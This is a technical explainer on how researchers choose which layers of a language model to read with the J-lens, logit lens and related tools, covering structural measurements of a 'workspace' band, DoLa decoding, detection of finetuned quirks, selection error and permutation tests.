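*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses five measurements to choose a band of layers for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five use the J-lens, whose matrix $J_\ell$ holds the average effect of small changes at layer $\ell$ on the final layer. Two examine only the lens's token directions (the rows of $W_U J_\ell$), and the other three examine its readouts over a large body of text. None requires a question, an answer or a target concept.

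### The five measurements

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares how two layers arrange the vocabulary. Take the matrix of J-lens vectors at layer $\ell$, with one row per token, and subtract the average row to get $X_\ell$. The table $G_\ell = X_\ell X_\ell^\top$ then lists the dot product of every pair of tokens at that layer. The linear version of CKA is the cosine between two layers' tables:

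$$\mathrm{CKA}(\ell,k)=\frac{\sum_{v,w} G_\ell(v,w)\,G_k(v,w)}{\sqrt{\sum_{v,w} G_\ell(v,w)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{v,w} G_k(v,w)^2}}.$$

CKA is 1 when both layers put the same tokens close together and the same tokens far apart.

CKA compares how two layers position tokens relative to each other, so it doesn't detect coordinate drift. In the Paris–Rome toy model, swapping the two coordinates moves both token directions but leaves CKA at exactly 1. A low value means the two layers group tokens differently. For example, one might place "spider" near "ant" while the other places it near unrelated fragments. In a heatmap with layers on both axes, a run of layers with similar groupings forms a bright square.

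*Effective dimensionality* is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share, say 90%, of the variance among the J-lens vectors. A low value means the tokens' vectors vary mostly along a few directions. In a four-dimensional stream, for example, the effective dimensionality is 1/4 if one direction carries 97% of the variance and 1 if each direction carries 25%.

Next-token agreement here is looser than before. It is the share of positions where the lens's top $k$ tokens include the model's top prediction for the next token.

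*Excess kurtosis* measures whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. For the scores $s_v$ of $V$ tokens with mean $\bar s$, it is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_v (s_v-\bar s)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{V}\sum_v (s_v-\bar s)^2\Big)^2}-3.$$

Scores that follow a bell curve give zero. The fourth power makes the result very sensitive to extreme scores. With 50,000 bell-shaped scores, moving one token to 10 standard deviations above the mean adds only about 0.2, but moving it to 20 adds about 3. The measure doesn't depend on which token stands out, so an echo of the input word counts as much as an intermediate concept with the same score.

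*Persistence* measures how often nearby positions share the same top token, compared with the same positions in shuffled order. Suppose the top tokens at eight neighboring positions are "ocean" four times and then "red" four times. Neighbors match in 6 of 7 cases. After shuffling, they match in 3 of 7 on average, so the real order doubles the rate. A layer that returned "the" at all eight positions would match every time in either order, so it would show no persistence above the baseline. The comparison therefore removes the effect of a constant preference for common words, which inflates some other scores.

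### From the curves to 38–92%

In Sonnet 4.5, the measurements change at roughly the same depths:

| Measurement | First third | Start of the band | Inside the band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | one block | block boundary | one long block | small separate block |
| Effective dimensionality | low | rises sharply | most of the stream | rises again, by less |
| Next-token agreement | mostly near zero | small rise | slow rise | steep rise |
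| Excess kurtosis | near zero | starts to rise | elevated | falls |
| Persistence | near the shuffled baseline | rises sharply | highest | falls back toward the baseline |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the CKA blocks by elimination. The last layer's vectors have to encode the next token, and the first layer has little to encode except the current one, so persistent, abstract content should be in the middle block. The persistence curve supports this more directly. They call the early block "sensory", the middle one the "workspace" and the late one "motor". The workspace runs from about 38% to about 92% of the model's depth.

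These figures are only as precise as the spacing between sampled layers. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so neighboring samples are about 4.2 percentage points apart. The band could therefore start anywhere between the samples at 33% and 38% and end anywhere between those at 92% and 96%. Sampling also makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, because a change spread over several of the model's layers can fall between two samples and look like a single step. They add that in some models the transition is more gradual and the blocks contain smaller blocks.

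In a 32-layer model, 0.38 × 32 ≈ 12 and 0.92 × 32 ≈ 29, so the band is layers 12–29. In an 80-layer model, the same fractions give layers 30–74. The sampling gap alone spans more than one layer in the smaller model and more than three in the larger one.

The readable band is likely to be narrower for the plain logit lens than for the J-lens. Between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the J-lens begins to recover intermediate concepts, but the logit lens mostly doesn't. Over this range, the cosine similarity between the two lenses' token vectors rises from near 0 to about 0.7, though their top words still seldom agree. The logit lens becomes useful from about 62% of the depth onward, so its comparable range is roughly layers 20–29 in a 32-layer model or 50–74 in an 80-layer model.

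The content also changes within the band. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet 4.5 either to name the country or to name one that the sentence did *not* describe. Removing the J-lens direction for "France" at 75–92% of the depth made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it at 38–54% barely affected the naming task but made the model fail the avoidance task about five times as often. The late layers seem to carry something closer to an intention to say the word, while the earlier ones carry a concept that the model uses for other purposes. This is a reason to give more weight to the first half of the band when looking for intermediate steps.

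### Could the band be an artifact of the lens?

Five measurements from one lens are weaker evidence than five separate experiments. In the early layers, the token vectors collapse into a small part of the residual stream. This collapse alone could make the readouts uninformative and cause low agreement, low kurtosis and low persistence.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens may miss content in the first third of the model. Alternatively, those layers may have no verbalizable content that the model uses and a linear method can read. The J-lens measurements can't distinguish between these explanations. The R-lens gives readable output at earlier layers, which supports the first explanation, at least in some open models.

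The evidence for where the band ends is stronger. In the last few layers, the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all converge on the same readout, the predicted next token. A fault in one lens is unlikely to produce this convergence.

To test the start of the band, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a word that was partly one country and partly another. Each token enters the model as a learned vector, its embedding. They replaced the embedding of a country name with the mixture

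$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A,$$

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 (all country B) to 1 (all country A). At each layer, they measured how far the state had moved from its pure-B value to its pure-A value. If $h_\ell(\alpha)$ is the state at the mixed token, this *projection share* is

$$s_\ell(\alpha)=\frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\|h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\|^2}.$$

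The share doesn't involve the J-lens or the unembedding. It is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A by construction, so only the way it changes between those endpoints is informative.

In early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so a half-and-half input gave a state about halfway between the two countries. From about 38% of the depth onward, the state stayed close to one country as $\alpha$ increased, then switched abruptly to the other. The switch was about equally sharp in all later layers. Global workspace theory, the account of consciousness from which the paper takes the term "workspace", predicts this kind of all-or-none transition, called ignition, when content enters the workspace.

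A second analysis locates the change less precisely. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the *transition width*, the increase in $\alpha$ needed to raise the share from 10% to 90%. A perfectly proportional response would have a width of 0.8. They split each state into a part along the two countries' J-lens vectors and a remainder without the 16 strongest J-lens vectors. The widths for both parts fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the depth, so the sharpening begins well before the band does and is nearly finished by 38%.

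They also checked individual trials at the most ambiguous mixture, because an average near 0.5 could come from some trials near 0 and others near 1, each matching one country. In early layers, the individual trials clustered around 0.5. By about halfway through the model, the J-lens part of the state had split into two groups near 0 and 1. In many trials the rest of the state was still near 0.5 at that depth, and it split clearly only by the middle of the band. J-lens vectors account for at most about 10% of the variance in the states, so most of the state splits later than the J-lens part.

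The experiment gives good evidence, independent of any lens, that the model's processing changes in this region. It is weaker evidence that the layers before 38% contain nothing readable, because a state can represent a country while still responding in proportion to a mixture. When the input was unambiguous, the country's name began to appear in J-lens readouts after only a few layers. These early readouts may do little more than repeat the input, like "Dallas" in its own column of the Gemma grid, but they show that the lens can recover some information there.

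Depth alone could also produce a switch. If each layer sharpened the response by 10%, 20 layers would make it nearly seven times as steep, without any special boundary. The model doesn't normally receive mixed embeddings, and the test covers only country names. A similar test with intermediate concepts, which don't enter through the embedding, would give more direct evidence about the layers that researchers want to read.

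Further evidence comes from the model's weights alone. Gurnee and colleagues took the directions that neurons in the multilayer perceptrons write to and measured how unevenly the attention heads of neighboring layers respond to them. A direction scores high when some heads are specialized for it. The scores rose moderately above the random level at the start of the band and fell back shortly afterward. Because the calculation doesn't use a lens, it supports the location of the boundary, but the moderate rise doesn't show what changes there.

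### Bands for five open models

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* applies almost the same procedure to five instruction-tuned models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Gong, Huang and Wang computed CKA and the four other measurements on held-out text, then fixed each band before looking at any task results. The last column shows what the 38–92% range would have given instead.

| Model | Layers | Chosen band | Share of depth | Range from 38–92% |
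|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4–29 | 12–91% | 12–29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 6–44 | 12–92% | 18–44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 6–37 | 15–92% | 15–37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 8–59 | 12–92% | 24–59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 34–75 | 42–94% | 30–74 |

Kurtosis alone would have misled Gong and colleagues in two of the models. It spikes in the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B and starts out high in Gemma-3-12B, in both cases before the top tokens become persistent. They attribute such early peaks to the embedding of the current token, or to an uneven spread of the token directions that favors certain words. Late peaks can come from the approaching output. In both Qwen models, concentration rises and falls several times within the band. Gong and colleagues therefore treated kurtosis as supporting evidence and followed sustained trends in the other measurements.

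The study then uses these bands to look for concepts that span several tokens. A J-lens readout can show "black hole" only as "black". The study's method, *Concept Lens*, takes tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible first tokens and has the model complete them with the original prompt in context. It inserts each completed phrase into a fixed passage that contains an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the statement that the capital of France is Paris. To get the phrase's vector, it takes the model's states during that unrelated statement and subtracts their usual average. It then converts this vector to the layer under study and ranks it against the whole vocabulary by how well its direction matches the original state.

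To check these vectors, Gong and colleagues split each of 500 ordinary single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and derived a vector from the pieces. The nearest of the 500 J-lens vectors was the one for the original word in 98.0–99.8% of cases.

The main test had 2,400 prompts, each requiring an unnamed concept of two to four tokens. A concept counted as found if it reached the top ten at any layer in the band. The table gives the percentage of concepts found with the J-lens, with the R-lens, and with the R-lens when the model proposed phrases from the prompt alone, without a first token from the lens.

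| Model | J-lens | R-lens | R-lens, no first-token clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 41.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 55.3 |

Most misses come from the proposal step. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, the J-lens version ranked it in the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of prompts. The last column shows that a model can often guess the phrase from the prompt, and in Qwen3.6-27B the lens's clue made the results worse. The success rates in this table therefore don't directly measure what the band's layers hold.

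Editing the vectors gives more direct evidence that they affect the model's answers. Gong and colleagues replaced one concept's vector with another's at fixed layers and counted a swap as clean if the new answer was in the top ten and the old one was not. J-lens vectors produced clean swaps in 15.7% of trials on Qwen3.6-27B and 38.2–59.0% on the other four models, compared with at most 1.6% for random directions of the same size.

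The rates can't confirm the boundaries either, because Gong and colleagues used one band per model and did not report how a shorter or longer one would have scored. Scoring by the best rank in the band also favors wider bands. In a separate experiment with lists of unrelated words, Gurnee and colleagues found about six of the words in the J-lens's top 25 across the whole band, but only one or two at a single layer. A random ordering of the same candidates almost never put the right phrase in the top ten, so width alone doesn't explain the successes, though it may add to them.

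The R-lens beat the J-lens by 15.2 to 24.2 points within the same bands. Gong and colleagues consider this consistent with the R-lens's better readouts in early layers. If early-layer readouts explain the gap, a band based on R-lens measurements might start even earlier, because the start of a band drawn from J-lens curves depends partly on where the J-lens begins to work.

Even a well-chosen band doesn't guarantee a readout. On 1,518 of the prompts, Gong and colleagues reworded the task as a question or an instruction ending in a request for only the answer. With the J-lens applied to the same layers each time, success rates across the wordings ranged from 0.3% to 4.2% on Qwen3-14B, 30.6% to 43.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 43.0% to 56.3% on Gemma-3-12B. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not form the concept reliably under these wordings.

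### Nine vision-language models

Models that take images as well as text are a harder test because the measurements disagree more often. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied three sizes each of Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which a language model processes together with the text. Huang and Wang fitted a J-lens to the language model using questions about images. Because image tokens far outnumber text tokens, Huang and Wang gave image, text and formatting tokens the same total weight per group and measured effects only on text positions.

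In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, CKA separates early layers from later ones, and dimensionality rises sharply near the start of the estimated band. Huang and Wang consider this rise a clearer marker than the broad blocks in the heatmaps. In Gemma, the token directions stay similar through much more of the network. The fraction of dimensions needed for 90% of the variance rises mainly near the output in the 4B and 27B models and stays low throughout in the 12B model. A workspace band in Gemma 3 12B would be hard to locate from geometry alone.

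Next-token agreement gives more uniform results. On 100 questions about images, Huang and Wang checked whether the lens's top eight tokens at each layer included the first token the model eventually produced. In all nine models, agreement stayed low in the early layers and rose mainly within the estimated band. However, they read the position just before the answer, where the next token is the answer itself, so a rise there can't show whether a layer holds an intermediate concept or is preparing the output.

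Huang and Wang set the boundaries by hand. For Gemma, they relied more on agreement, on how well the lens recovered object names and answers, and on whether a question about one object in an image raised that object's name above the others. They state that these readout results "do not provide independent validation" of the boundaries. When readouts improve inside Gemma's band, part of the improvement follows from how they drew the band. Structural measurements are supposed to prevent this circularity. Gong and colleagues' band for Gemma-3-12B does not have this problem, but the model's weak geometry is a reason to treat the band's starting layer with caution.

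An editing experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B gives better support for the band in that model. Huang and Wang showed the model a national flag and, in windows of 3, 5 or 9 consecutive layers, replaced the components of its state related to that country with those of another country. Edits in early windows seldom changed the answer. The success rate rose mainly as the end of the window moved through the estimated band, whether the model had to name the country or its capital. The edits still use directions from the lens, so a failure in early layers could mean that the lens has the wrong directions there.

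The pattern of blocks doesn't depend on a large fitting set. Huang and Wang fitted the J-lens for Qwen3-VL-8B on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared the CKA heatmaps. The broad division between early and late layers appeared with just one prompt, and the heatmap from 100 prompts was close to the one from 1,000. The blocks are therefore unlikely to be sampling noise. This test doesn't resolve the earlier objection, however, because a systematic fault in the J-lens would remain no matter how many prompts were used.

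### Why the percentages are only a starting guess

The upper boundary transfers well across the five text models. Using 92% of the depth gives exactly the layer that Gong and colleagues chose in four models and misses by one in Llama-3.3-70B. A plausible reason is that every model has to turn its state into a next-token prediction by its last layer. But the agreement may partly reflect habit, since they chose the boundaries by judgment, following Anthropic's work, and three of the five lower boundaries fall at exactly one eighth of the depth.

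The lower boundary doesn't transfer well between models. It lies between 12% and 15% of the depth in four of the models and at 42% in Llama-3.3-70B. Copying Anthropic's 38% would discard 28–31% of the chosen band in those four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it would skip layers 4 to 11. In Llama-3.3-70B, it would include four layers before the chosen start. The model family doesn't predict the boundary either, since the two Llama models are the furthest apart.

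Some of this variation may come from the criteria rather than the models. Gong and colleagues start the band once the rapid changes of the first layers have settled, while Gurnee and colleagues start it where several curves rise together. These rules could give different starting layers on the same curves. A separate replication also found the blocks less clear in Qwen3.6-27B than in Sonnet 4.5.

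Starting the band too late can hide an intermediate concept completely, while starting it too early adds noisy readouts and more chances for a false match. When testing whether a concept appears at all, starting too early is usually the easier error to correct, because a comparison with matched words can expose false matches. Recomputing the measurements is better than choosing between these errors. Computing CKA and dimensionality requires only the lens matrices, and the Qwen3-VL-8B results suggest that 100 fitting prompts are enough to see the blocks.

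## Choosing layers by rule or by result

Structural measurements require a fitted lens and a large sample of text, and many researchers choose layers in simpler ways. Some choose the last ten layers or the middle layer in advance. Others read many layers and keep the one that scores best, or let an algorithm pick a layer for each token. A fixed choice can miss the layers where the content appears, and choosing after seeing the scores can lead researchers to mistake noise for a finding.

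### Fixed windows and fixed layers

*The Latin Substrate* uses the last ten layers, where romanized word pieces were recognizable by eye. It tests whether a model passes through Latin letters when it converts a word from one non-Latin script to another, such as Malayalam to Greek. Its score, the *latent fraction*, is the share of generation steps at which a romanized piece of the word is the layer's top token with a probability above 0.1. Romanized pieces appeared in the upper layers of all five models tested.

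The last ten layers are 31% of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B but only 12.5% of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. If romanized pieces appeared at 75% of the depth in both models, this window would include them in the small model and miss them in the large one. The window also seems too short for the study's main example. In the 40-layer Llama-2-13B, romanized pieces were visible from about layer 20, but the last ten layers start at layer 31. The finding that romanized forms appear late in the network still stands, but the curves can't show where those forms first appear or whether they span a larger share of the layers in a large model than in a small one.

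In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) read only the middle layer of each model, because other groups' work led them to expect the richest representations there. They tested whether finetuning a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its activations even on unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the original and finetuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. It subtracts the original model's activations from the finetuned model's at each of the first five token positions, then averages over the passages. They decoded the average differences with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a short prompt and records what the model predicts next.

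Using a fixed layer prevents researchers from picking the one with the most convincing words. Minder and colleagues still chose among positions, however. A grading model marked which of the top 20 tokens related to the training subject, and they reported the highest share of relevant tokens at any of the five positions. By this measure, 20–80% of Patchscope's tokens were relevant, and the logit lens scored lower. The middle layer was therefore good enough for their purpose in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but it may not be the best layer for the logit lens.

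### How DoLa picks a layer

An algorithm can also choose the layer separately for each token. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, used this idea to make models' answers more factual. The name stands for decoding by contrasting layers. At each step of writing an answer, the method does the following:

1. Apply the logit lens at a set of candidate layers, which gives a readout $q_j$ for each layer $j$.
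2. Measure how far each readout is from the final output $p$.
3. Choose the layer $M$ whose readout is furthest away.
4. Discard every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
5. Divide each remaining token's final probability by its probability at layer $M$, and rescale the results to sum to one.

The distance in step 2 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $m$ and, unlike the KL divergence, gives the same value in either order:

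$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q_j)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_j\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q_j).$$

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Washington State. The final output gives "Seattle" 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.40, while layer $M$ gives them 0.45 and 0.05. The ratios are 1.1 and 8, so "Olympia" has a probability of 88% after rescaling. Without step 4, an implausible token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would beat both, with a ratio of 1,000.

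DoLa selects the layer $M$ whose predictions differ most from the output, then divides the output probabilities by that layer's to discount the tokens it favors. This choice is a poor guide to which layer a person should read, because a layer of pure noise also differs greatly from the output. If $M$ gives all the remaining tokens the same probability, the division leaves their relative probabilities in the output unchanged.

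The motivation came from a pattern in LLaMA-7B. The readout kept changing until the last few layers for names and dates, such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but had settled by the middle layers for function words and words copied from the question. Chuang and colleagues took the late changes as a sign that the upper layers were adding factual knowledge.

The choice is only partly automatic, because someone has to supply the candidate layers. Chuang and colleagues divided each LLaMA model into two to four buckets of consecutive layers and picked a bucket using validation data. The highest bucket worked best on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while the lowest worked best on FACTOR, where the model must pick the true continuation of a passage. Both results held for all four model sizes. They attribute the difference to answer length, because FACTOR's long completions contain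 many words that need no factual knowledge.

They also tried the best-scoring-layer rule, testing every early layer on a sample of math problems and using the best one for all tokens. On one tenth of the training problems, layer 10 was best and beat DoLa. On another tenth, layer 2 was best. Both tests used the same benchmark and model, so part of layer 10's lead was probably luck.

### DoLa in other model families

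*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models, whereas the original results came almost entirely from the first LLaMA family. For each model, the researchers tried four buckets, then six values of the cutoff in step 4, and reported the best-scoring setting. MC1 is the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gives the correct answer the highest score. MC2 is the share of probability that goes to correct answers. The FACTOR tests used its news passages.

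| Model | MC1, plain | MC1, DoLa | MC2, plain | MC2, DoLa | FACTOR, plain | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 41 | 52 | 58 | 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 43 | 44 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 49 | 49 | 76 | 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 37 | 52 | 51 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 48 | 48 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 58 | 51 | 69 | 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 40 | 40 | 67 | 67 |
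| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 54 | 54 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 56 | 56 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 63 | 46 | 82 | 82 |

On MC1, DoLa helped two models, made no difference to five and hurt three, even though the comparison favored it. The comparison used DoLa's best result from several settings but only one attempt at plain decoding.

The remaining gains may have little to do with layers. At the original cutoff of 0.1, Llama 1 7B scored at most 25.5% on MC1 and Pythia at most 23.0% with any bucket, about the same as with plain decoding, so their improvements seem to come from changing the cutoff. Part of the original result also came from a scoring error. Chuang and colleagues added the raw log ratios without rescaling them, which favored longer answers, and TruthfulQA's correct answer is often the longest. Fixing this reduced Llama 1 7B's MC2 score with DoLa from 64 to 52.

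Da Silva and colleagues plotted the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers at every layer to see why the method transfers so badly. In the models they examined, both probabilities stayed low through the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. If both answers have a probability of 0.0001 at layer $M$, dividing by that probability doesn't change their ratio. In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, the top token already had a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. OLMo's saved training checkpoints showed the sharp rise after only 100 billion of about 2,700 billion tokens, so a late phase of training can't have caused it in that model.

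*Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues) found that DoLa works poorly on non-English tasks because its early readout is in a different language from the final output. Their method contrasts the final output with a prediction made by running the model with some layers skipped, rather than with an early layer's readout. *ALW* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues) adapted the contrast for reasoning tasks, where it found that noise builds up across layers and makes predictions unstable.

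### When the layer changes the conclusion

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, show how much a result can depend on the layer. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They instilled each quirk in several ways, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They then asked whether someone could detect the quirk from the model's internals.

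For the logit lens, they adapted Minder and colleagues' approach and decoded the difference between each model and its ancestor on 10,000 chat exchanges. A judge model marked which of the top 100 tokens were related to the quirk, and the score was the total probability of those tokens, averaged over 35 positions. They tested layers 7, 14 and 15 of OLMo2-1B, whose 16 layers are numbered 0 to 15. To estimate a noise floor, they used the judge for one quirk to score models with a different quirk.

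At layer 7, the middle layer, every cake and Italian-food model scored at or below the noise floor. Only submarine models scored above it, and their scores were far lower than at later layers. The table gives percentage scores for six of the models.

| Quirk and training method | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, preference data within the original training | 0.005 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
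| Submarines, preference data added afterward | 0.029 | 10.1 | 20.8 |
| Submarines, example responses | 0.043 | 0.33 | 68.7 |
| Italian food, preference data within the original training | 2.4 | 0.27 | 0.009 |
| Italian food, example responses | 0.089 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Cake facts, synthetic documents | 0.018 | 0.42 | 2.4 |

Szablewski and colleagues say the submarine models score roughly ten times higher at the later layers than at layer 7, but their figures show the five models scoring 340 to 1,600 times higher at layer 15. A researcher who followed the middle-layer rule would have found almost nothing in these models, even though their quirk is clear at the end of the network.

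The layer also changes which training method seems to hide a quirk best. The submarine model trained on example responses has the lowest score of the five at layer 14 but the highest, 68.7%, at layer 15.

Six of the seven Italian-food models score highest at layer 7, so later layers don't always score higher. But none of those scores exceeds the noise floor for Italian food, so they aren't evidence that the quirk is readable at that layer. The floor is evidently high, perhaps because the cake models also produce food words, which the Italian-food judge might accept. Without the floor for comparison, an Italian-food score of 2.4% would have looked strong next to the submarine models' 0.005–0.048%.

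Layer 15 is the model's last layer, so its high scores mostly show that training shifted the predicted next tokens. These scores are useful for detecting a quirk, but they're weak evidence that late layers are a good place to look for intermediate concepts. Other techniques worked better at other layers in the same models. Adding the difference vector back into the model to exaggerate the quirk worked better at layer 7 for Italian food and at the later layers for submarines.

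### Why the best of many layers looks too good

In their main comparison, Szablewski and colleagues reported each model's highest score across the layers they tried. This is a common way to avoid committing to one layer, but it introduces *selection error*, the inflation that comes from picking a score because it is high.

Suppose all 48 layers of a model have a true score of 0.30, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 48 measured scores will be about 0.41 on average. The layer with that score is no better than the others, and new measurements of it would average 0.30. Selecting the highest score inflates the result and makes that layer look more important than the rest.

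The problem is worse for readout grids, which have many positions as well as many layers. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a lens that ranks them at random. The chance that a given concept lands in the top 25 of one cell is 25 in 100,000, or 0.025%. Now search 20 layers at 50 positions, which makes 1,000 cells. If the cells are independent, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1-(1-0.00025)^{1000}\approx 0.22.$$

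So a lens with no information would seem to detect the concept in about 22% of prompts. If the researcher accepts any of five words, including synonyms and translations, the figure rises to about 71%.

Real layers are correlated because each one adds an update to the state it receives. In the extreme case where all 20 layers return the same list at each position, the grid has only 50 independent cells, and the chance of at least one hit falls to 1.2%. The average number of hits per grid is still 0.25, because any hit appears in all 20 layers. Correlation therefore means that fewer grids contain false hits, but those hits are more convincing because a word that persists through 20 layers looks like a real finding.

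Frequent tokens raise the figure, because a lens doesn't rank the vocabulary at random. A word that it tends to rank high might reach the top 25 in 1% of cells on unrelated text, and would then almost certainly appear at least once in 1,000 independent cells. A word that it tends to rank low could have a chance well below 22%. The only way to know the rate for a particular concept and lens is to run the same search on texts unrelated to the concept.

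### Choosing on separate data or in advance

If the researcher picks the layer on one set of prompts and measures it on another, the reported score is free of selection error. The layer may still be a poor choice. On the math problems, layer 10 scored best on one sample and layer 2 on the next. A layer that works well on the validation prompts can also work poorly for the intended use, as DoLa showed by needing different buckets of layers for TruthfulQA and FACTOR. The method also requires enough prompts with known concepts to fill two sets.

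Fixing the band beforehand, for example from structural measurements, prevents the researcher from moving its edges to include a good result, but it does much less to reduce chance hits within the band. In a 32-layer model, a band of layers 12–29 has 18 layers, which gives 900 cells across 50 positions. A random ranking would produce a top-25 hit in about 20% of such grids, barely fewer than before. Fixing the position as well leaves 18 cells and reduces the chance to about 0.4%. This works when the researcher can name the right position in advance, such as the end of "the animal that spins webs", but a model may represent the concept at a different position.

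### Requiring several layers in a row

Requiring a signal to persist across layers seems like an easy way to rule out a layer that scores well by chance. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *One Mistake, Three Layers* on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. They trained a probe at each of its 48 blocks to identify the parts of a protein that form a binding pocket, so they could find the block where this information first becomes readable. Like the layers of a language model, Boltz-1's blocks update a running state, so neighboring blocks give similar scores.

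They first tried the rule on artificial data with 65 layers, where they knew that the signal began at layer 20. To imitate a transformer, they gave each layer's noise a correlation of 0.9 with the previous layer's:

$$\varepsilon_\ell = 0.9\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\;\eta_\ell,$$

where $\eta_\ell$ is fresh noise. With a weak signal, a rule that required three consecutive layers above a threshold put the start at layer 1, which is 19 layers too early. One chance rise near the input had carried over to its neighbors. With independent noise, the same rule gave layer 22. Requiring five consecutive layers recovered layer 20 exactly, even with correlated noise.

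This failure occurred only with weak signals. Both versions of the rule located strong signals exactly and correctly found nothing when there was no signal. But even the five-layer rule's exact answer for the weak signal is less certain than it appears, because repeating the analysis on resampled data gave starting points anywhere from layer 0 to layer 22.

They then measured false alarms on Boltz-1 itself. They shuffled the pocket labels within each protein, refitted the probes at all 48 blocks, and repeated this 100 times. Within each repeat, they used the same shuffle at every block, which preserved the correlation between layers. They set each block's threshold at the 96th lowest of its 100 shuffled scores, so about 5% of chance results would exceed it. The table compares the share of shuffled curves that passed each rule with the share expected if the 48 blocks were independent.

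| Layers required in a row | Expected if independent | Measured on Boltz-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | about 70% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 12–17% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4–7% |

Correlation made a single false crossing less common but false runs of three far more common, as in the grid of random rankings. Cubing 5% would therefore badly underestimate the risk of such a run. Testing each layer separately doesn't reveal the problem, because each layer's threshold is correct on its own.

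Rahimimovassagh and colleagues chose a run length of five for data with a particular depth and correlation, so a logit lens on a 16-layer model would need its own calibration. Requiring a run that long can also reject correct readouts. In the Dallas example, "Texas" was the top word of the last column for two layers at most before "Dallas" replaced it, so a five-layer rule for the top word would have discarded "Texas". Counting layers where "Texas" is in the top ten would be less strict, but easier to satisfy by chance.

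With a persistence rule, a difference in signal strength can also look like a difference in timing. If two concepts enter at the same layer but one has a weaker signal, the weaker one crosses the threshold later. Any comparison of when two concepts, or two models, first become readable therefore needs a check that the difference isn't just one of strength. In Boltz-1, all the real curves were above the threshold from the first block to the last, so there were no differences in timing to check.

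### Shuffling the whole search

The shuffling procedure can also calibrate a search through readout grids. Suppose a researcher has 50 prompts, each with one intermediate concept, and counts how many concepts reach the top 25 anywhere in the band. The test has four steps:

1. Run the search with the correct pairs and record the count.
2. Reassign the concepts to the prompts at random, keeping each assignment the same at every layer and position.
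3. Repeat the complete search with the wrong pairs and record the new count.
4. Do this many times and see how often the wrong pairs do as well as the right ones.

If 12 of 1,000 reassignments match or beat the real count, the $p$-value is $(12+1)/(1{,}000+1)$, or about 1.3%. The reassigned pairs go through the same layers, positions and lens as the real ones, so the test accounts for correlated layers and favored tokens without the researcher having to model either. The test also accounts for choosing the best layer, provided that the researcher repeats the choice for each reassignment. Testing the reassignments only at the layer that was best on the real data would leave the selection error in place.

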